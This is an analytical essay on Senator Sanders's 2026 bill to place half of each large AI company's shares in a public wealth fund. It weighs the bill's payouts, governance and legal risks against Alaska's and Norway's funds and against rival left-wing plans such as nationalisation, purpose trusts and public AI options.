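On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public half ownership of each big AI company. Few left-wing proposals are as exact about who would own AI, and the bill is specific enough for anyone to check its calculations.

### What the government would take

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), a U.S. Senate bill, would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, large AI models or advanced robots. It would therefore cover chip designers such as Nvidia, the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft, and makers of factory robots, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

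Each company would pay the tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half of the 200. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The Treasury would get half of every class of share, so if a founder held special shares with ten votes each, the government would hold just as many of them.

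Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company later issues shares, including shares it gives to staff as pay, half of the new issue goes to the fund (Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026)). Suppose a company is worth 1,000, with the fund and the private owners holding 500 each, and it sells new shares for 100 to build a data centre worth 100. The company is then worth 1,100, of which the fund owns 550, the new investors 100 and the old private owners 450. The old owners have lost 50 even though the data centre is worth what it cost, and they break even only if it turns out to be worth 200. The company could avoid this by borrowing or spending its own profits, but AI companies without profits have relied heavily on selling shares.

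Companies with both AI and other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them. The AI business could not belong to a company that did anything else, or share a director or run a joint venture with one. Google would have to split its Gemini models from its search engine, which now uses them to write answers, and Microsoft would have to give up its stake in OpenAI. AT&T took two years to break up its telephone monopoly after agreeing to do so in 1982.

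The bill includes measures against evasion. A company that underpays would owe 60% instead of 50%. Moving its legal home abroad would usually not help if its old shareholders still held most of the new company, or if its managers stayed in the United States. Customers who buy more than $25 million of AI products would have to report the purchase to the tax authorities, according to the summary accompanying the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

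### Who would vote the shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would hold the shares. The president would choose its seven members from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. One seat would be for labour, and others for experts in fund management, AI and privacy. Commissioners could not own AI shares, and could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving.

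No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. But when one party controls both chambers of Congress, its leaders write all the lists of candidates. If the bill had passed in 2026, Republicans would have written the lists and Donald Trump would have chosen from them. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, although the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials in this way since 2020.

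The commission would appoint as many directors to each company's board as its shares allow. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could put those goals ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for doing so. Half the votes is not a majority, but the commission would usually win because the other shareholders would seldom all vote against it.

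Sanders said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). His bill makes this harder than necessary. It forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. This is sensible, since an owner of half of every rival could run a cartel. But if the commission delayed a model at OpenAI, Anthropic could still release its own, and delaying that one too would arguably break the rule. Such competition is one of the main reasons the companies don't slow down on their own.

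Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that he also expects board members to stop decisions that could cause widespread job losses. They would have no say in many of those decisions, because the AI companies' customers would make them. For example, the fund would own no part of a bank that replaces its call centre with software.

### A thousand dollars a year

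Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the covered businesses are worth $14 trillion. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American.

That figure is a maximum. The summary describes a fund that "will distribute" 5%, but the bill only has the money "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress would have to pass another law to spend it. Congress could also spend the money on health care, education or housing, which would make the cheques smaller.

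Raising the cash is a bigger problem, because the bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, and acknowledged that many AI firms are not currently profitable. A company pays the same dividend on every share of a class, so for the fund to receive $350 billion a year, private shareholders would have to receive $350 billion too, for a total of $700 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

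Those firms pay out a little over 1% of their value each year. At 1.2%, the fund would receive $84 billion, or about $250 per person. The commission could vote for higher dividends, but the companies would have less to invest, and half the money would go to the shareholders whose wealth Sanders wants to reduce.

The tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, concludes that the government would have to sell shares to raise money, and might eventually have none left. This is too pessimistic about the money, because a fund that sells 5% of its shares every year keeps its value as long as share prices rise by a little over 5% a year. But the fund would lose control, because its stake in each company would fall from a half to a quarter in about 14 years.

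The median full-time American worker earns roughly $1,200 a week, so the yearly payment would replace less than one week's pay. To pay everyone the $12,000 a year that people received in the OpenResearch trial, the fund would need $84 trillion. The AI companies would then have to be worth $168 trillion, nearly the net worth of all American households today.

The fund would grow with the companies, as Sanders's office expects, but how much lost pay it could replace depends on how much of the gain AI companies keep. In the example firm that cut its wage bill from 60 to 20, workers lost 40. Suppose the firm pays an AI company 10 a year for the software, all of it profit for the AI company, and the firm's owners keep the other 30. The fund owns half of the AI company, so its share is 5. If the AI company had no competitors and could charge the full 40, the fund's share would be 20. The fund would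 therefore replace more lost pay when AI companies face less competition, although the commission is supposed to promote competition.

### Alaska and Norway

Sanders often cites existing public funds as precedents. The two best known differ from his in where their money came from and what they own.

| | Alaska | Norway | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | The state's oil income | The state's oil and gas income | New shares in AI companies |
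| Value | $91 billion | About $2 trillion | $7 trillion (estimate) |
| Value per resident | About $123,000 | About $360,000 | About $20,000 |
| What it owns | Shares, bonds and property around the world | Small stakes in thousands of foreign companies | Half of each large American AI business |
| Who receives the payout | The state budget and every resident | The government budget | Whoever Congress chooses |

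Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982. The bill lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Under a 2018 law, the legislature can take about 5% of the fund's average value each year, the same rate as in Sanders's bill. That is around $5,000 per resident, and most of it now pays for public services. Congress would also be tempted to spend the money on public services instead of dividends.

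The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied the dividend's effect on work by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. The dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, and part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggested that when everyone gets the money, local spending creates jobs, which offsets any wish to work less. This is encouraging for supporters of small universal payments, but a payment large enough to live on could have a different effect.

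Norway's government adds the expected return of its sovereign wealth fund, about 3% a year, to its budget rather than paying it directly to citizens. The fund may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any company, and on average it owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. Where Norway wants control, it uses other means, such as the state's separate two-thirds stake in the oil company Equinor. Sanders would have one body both earn income for the public and decide what AI companies may do, and a decision that is good for safety may well reduce that income.

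A fund that owns only AI companies also has no other assets to offset the losses if their shares collapse. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. The government would have spent nothing on the shares, but the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and its payments would shrink.

### Taxes without cash

The bill follows a proposal by two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. They explained it to the left in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, on the blog of the Law and Political Economy Project, a network of legal scholars. They start by observing that nothing requires people to pay taxes in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back into Chesapeake Bay so that new oysters could grow on them. Technology billionaires hold their wealth in shares, so Bearer-Friend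 and Polcz think the government should collect tax from them in shares.

Proponents of a tax paid in shares argue that it raises money, takes that money from shareholders, who can best afford it, and gives the public votes inside the companies. A company can use accounting to reduce its taxable profit, but it is much harder to reduce the value of the public's half of the shares without also reducing the value of the other half. In the GW Today interview *How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Bearer-Friend added that the tax would come on top of existing ones. If the AI boom proves to be a bubble, the government will not have given up any other revenue.

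The two professors had never named a rate, so the 50% figure comes from Sanders. They also suggest that a tax of 2% of the shares of every company listed in the United States would raise a trillion dollars, which they would use for reparations. This broader tax makes more sense than the bill as a way to replace lost wages, because it would also cover companies that use AI to spend less on wages.

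The oyster case is a weak precedent for taking half of OpenAI because it concerned a state, and Congress works under different limits. The Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes, such as a tax on land, among the states by population. Sanders calls his tax an excise, which is exempt from this rule. The companies would surely argue in court that a tax on owning a business is direct, or that the government is taking their property without compensation.

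### Property, investment and control

Sanders's moral case is that AI companies built their models from other people's work. The bill calls AI a "public resource", and in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* Sanders wrote that the companies had essentially stolen the work of writers, musicians, teachers and others.

The free-market International Center for Law & Economics' *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* replies that this argument mistakes raw data for the source of value and ignores the skill and judgement that turned the data into a product. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out that Alaska and Norway put aside income from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

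Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that the models would be worthless without the public's data. But they would be equally worthless without electricity, and power companies are paid for the electricity they supply, not given half the business. Most of the writers whose work was used weren't paid, which is a real grievance, but it justifies paying writers, including the many who are not American. It doesn't explain why chip and robot makers should owe anything, or why every American should get the same amount. The professors' other argument, that people will need a new source of income if AI replaces their wages, is much better, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the training data.

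Critics have the stronger case on investment. The Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford, notes that AI's value, unlike oil's, depends on private firms continuing to innovate. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that firms would structure themselves around a political threshold. The American Action Forum expects the bill to slow innovation.

The bill would tax every company that grows past $200 million in AI sales, so it could discourage investment in young companies. The usual defence of a one-time wealth tax, that it can't discourage investments people have already made, holds only if they believe the tax won't be repeated. The owners of a start-up worth $10 billion with $190 million in AI sales would lose half the company if those sales grew by another $10 million. Some founders would sell early or deliberately stay small. They couldn't avoid the tax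 by splitting the company, since the bill counts firms under common control as one. The Meidner plan had no such threshold and would have diluted Swedish shareholders gradually, in proportion to profits. Sanders might count some slowing of AI as a benefit, but this rule would slow young companies and leave the largest ones, once they had paid the tax, with fewer challengers.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a law at least gives companies certainty. They contrast it with the government's orders in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model abruptly. A law is probably better for the companies than dealing with a president case by case, but they would still prefer to keep the half that the bill would make public.

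The Hoover article focuses mainly on political control. It describes how the Social Security Act of 1935 planned a large reserve funded by payroll taxes, which some people wanted to invest in shares. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported Social Security, feared that this would concentrate too much power in Washington. Congress restricted the reserve to government bonds, and within four years it had largely given up on building a large one. A future government could similarly raid an AI fund during a recession or a war.

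The bill has some protection against that. It bars any payout that would require selling shares, so Congress couldn't turn the shares into cash simply by voting itself a bigger payout. But Congress could repeal that clause, which also makes the $1,000 so hard to pay. Hoover's preferred model, the Canadian pension fund, is safer in this respect because changing its law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces.

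DeHaven objects that a government can't neutrally regulate companies it partly owns, since it buys from them, taxes them and investigates them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on the commission's independence, which they compare with the Federal Reserve's, and on its conflict-of-interest rules. Those rules stop commissioners from profiting personally, but they don't address the conflict facing a Congress that is used to spending $350 billion a year from AI companies and is then asked to pass a law that would cut their value.

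Avi-Yonah sees a similar danger that, if AI did serious harm, voters might blame the government for owning half of it and failing to stop it. He still thinks the proposal is a good beginning, mainly because of the control it could bring. He would add a "golden share", a special share that gives the government regulatory control, and may even want to regulate AI companies like public utilities, as American reformers did with railways and power companies. A golden share requires no dividend or forced sale, so it avoids most of the financial difficulties, but it also provides no income to anyone.

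### Trump, Altman and the voters

Sanders announced his plan at the beginning of June, before he had a bill, and within days the idea of public stakes in AI companies had some unexpected supporters. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked to meet Sanders and told him that he also wanted the public to own part of the companies, but couldn't support a 50% stake (Fortune (2026)). Trump told reporters that public stakes would be "almost" a partnership with Americans and would make them rich (Axios' *Trump* (2026)).

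In February 2025 Trump had already ordered plans for a national wealth fund, without mentioning AI. DeHaven notes that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one. By mid-June 2026 the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children (Fortune (2026)). In July The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in early talks about the stake.

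People discussing a voluntary plan considered stakes of 1% to 5%. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion and notes that the stake would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow.

Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, write that public co-ownership of AI "now commands bipartisan consensus". This overstates the agreement, since one side wants a law giving the public half the shares, with votes, and the other wants a few per cent by voluntary agreement. They strongly criticise the voluntary version, which they expect to produce stakes without votes that a later president could cancel. They also think that AI companies would be using it to bribe Trump to hold back regulation, though they offer no evidence of such a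 bargain. Still, a company giving away billions of dollars would probably want something in return, and if the deal were made in private, it would be hard to find out what.

The bill went to committee on the day Sanders introduced it and was still there in mid-August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). The progressive campaign group MoveOn has a petition supporting it, *Tell Congress*. Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

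Voters like the idea much more than Congress does. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults, conducted in the second half of June and split at random into two equal groups. In the first group, 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, including 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. The second group was asked the same question with Sanders's name attached, and 64% were in favour. That five-point gap could be chance, but the eleven-point gap among Republicans is more likely to be real.

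The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* cautions that the wording of such questions affects the answers. This question offered people a share in something valuable and, as Verasight describes it, did not mention possible effects on investment or on pension funds that hold AI shares. People who had heard these objections would probably be less supportive. The bill would put both government and company representatives on AI companies' boards. In the same survey, only 30% trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether an AI model is safe, and 14% trusted Anthropic more, so many people trusted neither.

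## Left-wing objections to the Sanders bill and rival ownership plans, June to December 2026

The left was more divided over the Sanders bill than the voters in the June survey were. From June 2026 the magazine Jacobin ran articles for and against it, and other left-wing writers debated it elsewhere. The writers disagreed mainly about whether a new owner would change how AI affects people, and whether the American government should be that owner.

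### The case for nationalisation

The philosopher Ben Burgis wanted the public to own more than half of the AI companies. In his Jacobin article *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI*, he argued that if executives are right that AI will destroy huge numbers of jobs, they can hardly call it unfair for the public to take part of their companies. This addresses the fairness complaint, but an executive could agree that the public is owed something and still prefer to pay it as a tax, as Dario Amodei does.

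Dustin Guastella, a Teamsters union official in Philadelphia, wrote Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* with a crash in mind. AI stocks make up about a third of the American market, so he expects the government to have to deal with the industry sooner or later, and he doesn't want it to repeat the rescue of the car makers. In the article's Spanish translation, *La IA, otro ejemplo de miles de millones públicos*, Guastella (2026) recalls that the government came to own 61% of General Motors and received no dividends. President Obama said that he had no interest in running the company, so even a majority stake did little for the public. The Treasury sold its last shares in 2013, having recovered about $10 billion less than it put in, and the company later spent $10 billion in 2023 and $6 billion in 2024 buying back its own shares. This supports Guastella's demand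 for lasting ownership, but it also suggests that owning shares achieves little if officials don't use them.

Guastella also criticises reformers who treat AI like a hurricane, something to prepare for with cash payments and retraining. Unlike a hurricane, he points out, AI has designers and owners, and its effects follow from the owners' decisions. He is right that a basic income leaves those decisions alone. But he also argues that banning AI in America would only move it abroad, because the profits are irresistible. If so, a public owner that wanted to automate more slowly would also face foreign rivals.

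The think tank People's Policy Project (2026) collected and answered the objections to the fund in a piece that Jacobin reprinted as *The Criticisms of Bernie's AI Wealth Fund Idea Don't Hold Up*. It thinks "sovereign wealth fund" is the wrong name, because such funds usually hold small stakes in many companies, while the public's stakes would be closer to Norway's 54% of the telecoms company Telenor. It puts the public's half of OpenAI, Anthropic and a separate Gemini company at over $1 trillion. Sanders's office estimated $7 trillion for everything the bill covers, so most of the fund would come from chip makers, cloud businesses and other companies that did not train models on people's books.

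The economist Dean Baker had asked why any progressive would want to give Donald Trump more power over business, and accused Trump of pressing the television network CBS to silence a critic. People's Policy Project replied that the government owns no part of CBS, and owned no part of Anthropic when it forced the company to withdraw its Fable model. It argued that Trump has done little with the ownership powers he does have. He stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, from outsourcing some computing jobs, and he used a special share in U.S. Steel to keep an Illinois plant open. The reply did not mention that Trump dismissed TVA directors in 2025, which left the board without enough members to make major decisions for months.

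The think tank also argues that an owner can act faster and more precisely than a regulator, who may need years to write a rule. That is a good reason to want shares in a fast-moving industry, but it weakens the reassurance about Trump, because shares that let the government steer an AI company towards safety would let a president steer it towards propaganda just as precisely.

Other critics fear that a government with half the shares would regulate too lightly. People's Policy Project sees a contradiction between opponents of public ownership who expect too much government control and those who expect too little, and it thinks the result depends on what officials want. Norway's state oil company, Equinor, makes large profits, while Sweden's state-owned Samhall exists to employ disabled people. But the two fears are compatible, because a government could neglect safety to protect the share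 price and still use its board seats against its critics.

### A weapon against wages

Other Jacobin contributors rejected the bill because they reject AI. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* calls for a socialist movement against AI. It argues that knowledge gives workers bargaining power only while employers can't get it more cheaply elsewhere, and that investors are spending billions on AI so that employers can pay knowledgeable workers less. In the article's view, nationalising AI would not change that purpose.

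This is a fair criticism of the bill, since a bank has the same reason to cut staff whoever owns the company that sells it the software. Public employers behave similarly, as when Britain's Legal Aid Agency automated its case workers' job.

In Jacobin, Nuno Teles accepts that AI cheapens skilled work but still wants public control, and he warns the left against "the temptations of Luddism". The disagreement over wages depends more on who owns the firm that uses the software than on who owns the firm that makes it. If the staff owned a bank, for example, they could take the saving as shorter hours.

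The contributors also overlook the people who gain when knowledge gets cheaper. When the price of legal advice falls, lawyers lose income but their clients save money, and many of those clients are workers. Loren Cole, the cook who beat a parking fine with ChatGPT, had only £60 at stake, so it would not have made sense to pay a solicitor much to fight it. A movement against AI would have to tell people like him to give up this kind of help.

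### Citizens as shareholders

The labour journalist Hamilton Nolan feared that the fund would change how voters think. His *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, published in June, lists four things the left worries about: extreme wealth, lost jobs, damage to people's ability to think, and a superintelligence that enslaves humanity. Nolan argues that taking half the shares in AI companies would reduce the first. But the companies become more profitable as they automate more jobs and spread further into schools and the arts, so citizens who saw themselves as investors would have a reason to stop opposing the other three. He points to the experience of union pension fund trustees as evidence that an investment can overpower political beliefs.

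At the dividends big companies normally pay, the Sanders fund would send each American about $250 a year, too little to make up for losing a $60,000 job. Retired people have no wage to lose, though, and they vote in large numbers, so the investor mentality would probably appear among them first. It would spread if advanced AI eliminated most wages and people came to live on the fund. A safety rule that cut profits would then cut everyone's income, at the time when such rules mattered most.

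Nolan would regulate AI companies strictly and tax them heavily. But a government that takes half of a company's profits in tax also gains when those profits rise. Nolan's allies Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (the headline continues "But We Think This Is Better"), blame Norway's timidity on climate partly on its fund's oil shares. Yet the fund owns only small stakes in foreign companies, and most of Norway's oil income comes from a 78% tax on oil profits and the state's direct share in its own fields. Taxes can therefore make a government dependent on an industry too, although they don't pay citizens a yearly dividend that reminds them of the dependence.

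Nolan also thinks the government doesn't need a fund to send people money. It issues the dollar, so Congress can vote for the payments, as it did during the pandemic, and inflation is the real limit. The economist Stephanie Kelton compares a government saving up dollars to a stadium saving up points for the Super Bowl. Inflation is still a serious limit, since American prices were rising by 9% a year by mid-2022 and most economists attribute some of that to pandemic spending. Advanced AI would loosen the limit, because machines would produce more goods for the new money to buy. Nolan accepts that a fund might make AI payments harder for politicians to cut, as happened with Social Security, because people believe they have earned their pensions by paying in.

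### Which public

Several writers want AI out of private hands but don't trust the American state to represent the public. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, published in July, recounts the economist Cecilia Rikap's warning about a "nationalist trap". People all over the world produced the data that trained the models, but the Sanders fund would pay only Americans. The article agrees with Rikap that ownership is not the same as control, and argues that working-class institutions, not elected officials, should have the power to decide. It says decisions should start from whom AI affects and how deeply, which quite possibly makes workers in threatened jobs the largest stakeholders.

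That principle is hard to turn into a vote. Suppose a translation model costs 50,000 translators £20,000 a year each and saves 50 million readers £20 a year each, so that both sides have £1 billion at stake. The readers win by a thousand to one if everyone affected gets one vote, but the two sides tie if votes are proportional to what each person stands to gain or lose. A better outcome would be to use the model and pay the translators out of the readers' savings, but unions have no power to tax readers, so this would still require the state.

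In *Nationalization* (2026), John Case, a former electronics worker and union organiser, thinks that nationalising AI would encourage the rivalry between countries that makes it dangerous. The article is on the Communist Party USA's website, with a note saying it may not reflect the party's position. Case would instead internationalise AI development and the energy supply behind it, and put the finance for both under public control. He does not name a body that could do this, and the job would be large, since he puts the cost of America's planned data centres at $8.2 trillion over roughly a decade.

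Case also uses Marx's theory that only human labour creates value. He argues that if machines replace the workers, profit eventually has no source. In the economists' models where robots operate other robots, however, the robots' owners keep earning as long as the robots produce things people will pay for. If Case were right, the Sanders fund would end up holding worthless shares.

A week before the bill appeared, Evan Blake attacked the plan on the World Socialist Web Site (2026). He predicted that a government holding half the shares would be a "junior partner" of the billionaires and would have a strong interest in keeping share prices up. The "junior partner" claim is doubtful, because half the votes would usually be enough to win. Blake also calls Norway's fund an instrument of austerity because the government limits what it spends to about 3% of the fund's value each year. That description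 fits poorly, since the 3% pays for at least a fifth of the Norwegian state's budget.

Blake instead proposes to expropriate the technology companies and turn them into public utilities under workers' control, with no job losses and a much shorter week on full pay. In a single workplace, this is the story of liberation again, in which all thirty workers stay and share the remaining work. It is less clear who "the workers" are at an AI company. If they are its few thousand engineers, the people their software replaces still have no vote.

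Late in the year, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* for nationalisation as a kind of disarmament. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. He also accuses Anthropic of thinking that a model should be allowed to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. This distorts the company's figure, which marks the danger at which a government should be able to block a model's release and does not permit a smaller number of deaths. He has a stronger point when he asks why a private company should propose the threshold at all.

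The difficulty with public ownership is that the government would control a technology it already uses as a weapon. Blake reports that the American military used Claude to help generate more than 1,000 bombing targets on the first day of its war with Iran. Public ownership would remove the oligarchs, but it would also leave one fewer outsider able to refuse the security agencies.

### Purpose trusts

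The economist Peter Dorman wants AI to be owned by neither the state nor private investors. In *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (Jacobin, 2026), he gives three reasons for changing the owner: the wealth and political power of a few people, the damage done by the race for market share, and the difficulty of regulating AI from outside. He thinks rules on training or on how a model answers would always be out of date, although he would immediately ban chatbots from calling themselves "I".

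Dorman accepts that state ownership would spread the wealth and give regulators better information. But he argues that voters choose representatives only every few years, and that their influence is weak by the time a decision reaches an official. He adds that people want different things from AI, such as privacy from companies that work out the highest price each customer will pay. He proposes putting AI under "purpose trusts", so that several priorities and approaches can coexist.

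In an ordinary trust, the founder gives property to trustees, who must manage it for particular people, called beneficiaries. The beneficiaries can take the trustees to court. A purpose trust has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries. American law already allows trusts for pets and for frozen human remains, neither of which can sue. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that the old rule requiring beneficiaries existed mainly so that somebody could monitor the trustees. A purpose trust needs someone else to do this, and Delaware law lets the founder name a person to enforce the trust.

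One AI company, Anthropic, already has such a trust. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), five trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them choose one of the company's five directors at first, and a majority of the board after certain dates or once the company has raised certain amounts. The profits still belong to private investors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Patagonia, the clothing company, went further in 2022. Its owners gave all the voting shares to a purpose trust and the rest to a non-profit that spends the dividends on protecting nature.

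Several trusts with different aims could coexist without a national vote on which aim mattered most. Suppose a law divided three AI companies among three trusts, whose founding documents gave priority to privacy, scientific research and small languages respectively. Each trust would hire managers, sell its services to cover its costs, and turn down business that conflicted with its aim. A clinic worried about its patients' records would buy from the privacy trust, and a school in Wales might choose the languages trust.

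This works when customers can choose the purpose they want, but not when the harm falls on someone else. If the privacy trust refused to help shops set personalized prices, the shops could hire the research trust, whose founding document doesn't cover shopping, and the overcharged customers would have no say in that choice. Dorman's own example of privacy therefore needs a law that applies to every trust. Somebody also has to choose the aims and the first trustees, and if a government does that, it regains some of its power.

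Denmark's foundation-owned companies provide better evidence than any American trust. The Hedgehog Review traces them back to 1876, when the brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation to advance the science of brewing. He later wanted to protect the quality of his beer from his son, who was willing to lower it for short-term profit. The foundation still controls the company. But good beer also sells well, so Carlsberg's purpose rarely cost it much money. An AI company, by contrast, could lose its customers and staff if it delayed a product for a year.

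*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, describes this pressure as "amoral drift", the pull of companies with a social mission back towards profit. OpenAI is the best-known case. In November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled it dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Purpose trusts that owned all the shares would have no outside investors to satisfy, but they would still need engineers whom rivals could hire away.

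### A public option

A public option for AI would compete with private companies and otherwise leave them alone. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who called for public AI models in the Boston Review forum, want public institutions to run them under democratic control. An earlier essay on Schneier's website, *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, starts with the promises technology companies have broken, such as Google's retired "don't be evil". If people can use a decent public model, companies have to match its price and conduct to keep their customers. Supporters of a public option in American health insurance made the same argument.

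How well this works depends on the gap in quality. Suppose the public assistant costs $10 a month and a customer thinks the private one is worth $15 more. The company can charge her up to $25. If the gap grows to $60, the company can charge her up to $70, and the public model hardly limits its price.

Their main example is Apertus, which Swiss universities and public researchers built with suitably licensed data and a public supercomputer that runs on renewable power. Nathan Sanders and Schneier concede that Apertus does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but they rate it far higher on transparency, sustainability and respect for copyright. The supercomputer, Alps, has a little over 10,000 AI chips, while a 200-megawatt data centre, which Case says costs $8.2 billion, has room for 100,000 or more.

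Spain and Singapore also have public models. Recent versions of Singapore's model, SEA-LION, were cheaper to build because they adapt free models from Google and Alibaba and improve them for Southeast Asian languages. The result is useful, but Singapore depends on those companies for the next improvement.

People outside the left have doubted that governments can keep up. Lockwood (2024), who worked in the AI infrastructure business, wrote in *A critique of the call for public AI* that papers on the subject often describe the industry as it was six months earlier, which is "an eternity" in that business. Free Chinese models are only some months behind the best private ones, so they already limit prices more than Apertus does. The public option can add a model whose training data anyone can inspect, run by an institution that doesn't sell advertising.

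It pays nobody, so Nathan Sanders and Schneier would add a tax on the electricity data centres use, which Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed. The International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use about 430 terawatt-hours in 2030. If use didn't fall, a tax of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, about what industrial customers now pay for their power, would raise $34 billion a year, or $100 for each American.

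### If the companies lose their value

The plans differ most in a crash. The last column below follows from how each plan works, whether or not its supporters discuss it.

| Plan | Who owns | Who decides | Who is paid | If AI companies lose their value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | The public and private investors, half each | A federal commission votes half the shares | Whoever Congress chooses | Payments shrink, and the government has a reason to prop up the companies |
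| Regulation and tax (Nolan) | Private investors | Company boards, within strict rules | Whoever Congress chooses | Tax income falls, but Congress can still vote for payments |
| Workers' control (Blake) | The international working class | Workers | Workers, through shorter hours on full pay | No shares to fall, but the services need other funding |
| Purpose trusts (Dorman) | Several trusts | Trustees, bound by each trust's purpose | Depends on each purpose | Trustees keep control but have less to spend |
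| Public option (Nathan Sanders and Schneier) | Public bodies own their models, and companies own theirs | Public bodies, and customers who can switch | The government, through an energy tax | Public models keep running on public money |
| National labs after a crash (Schneier and Nathan Sanders) | The government | Congress and local utilities | Nobody directly; people get the AI | The plan begins here |

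In June Nathan Sanders and Schneier preferred an energy tax and a public option to public stakes in AI companies, though they did not rule stakes out. By August the share prices of SpaceX and Nvidia had fallen, and Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposed that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandoned them. The two companies' research would go to national laboratories, and their computing to local or regional utilities like those that supply water. Model training would continue only as far as the public benefit justified the cost, and the "fanciful" goal of replacing humans would be dropped. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

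That goal is less fanciful than they suggest, now that AI systems can do days of skilled work unaided and settle old problems in mathematics. Pay could be a bigger problem. Schneier and Sanders say anyone unhappy with a civil service salary can leave if the remaining private labs can afford to pay more. If only OpenAI and Anthropic failed, Google could hire their best people within weeks, and the government would own outdated models.

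The timing does make ownership cheap. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) insists that he never meant to rescue the AI companies, and would give their owners $20 and bus fare. The Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes property, so $20 would be legal only for a company worth about that much. A bankrupt company is close to that, because its shareholders usually get nothing. But its lenders are paid first, and they might hold claims on the data centres. To keep the service running, the government would have to buy the computers from them or rent some elsewhere, and Guastella's warning about General Motors would apply to the terms.

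Shares in AI companies could also lose their value if AI worked well but became too cheap. Schneier and Sanders observe that the leading models perform much alike and that free ones are close behind. If competition pushed the price of AI down to the cost of chips and electricity, the Sanders fund would own half of an unprofitable industry, and the firms that use AI would keep most of what they saved on wages. Nolan's taxes would have to cover those firms too.
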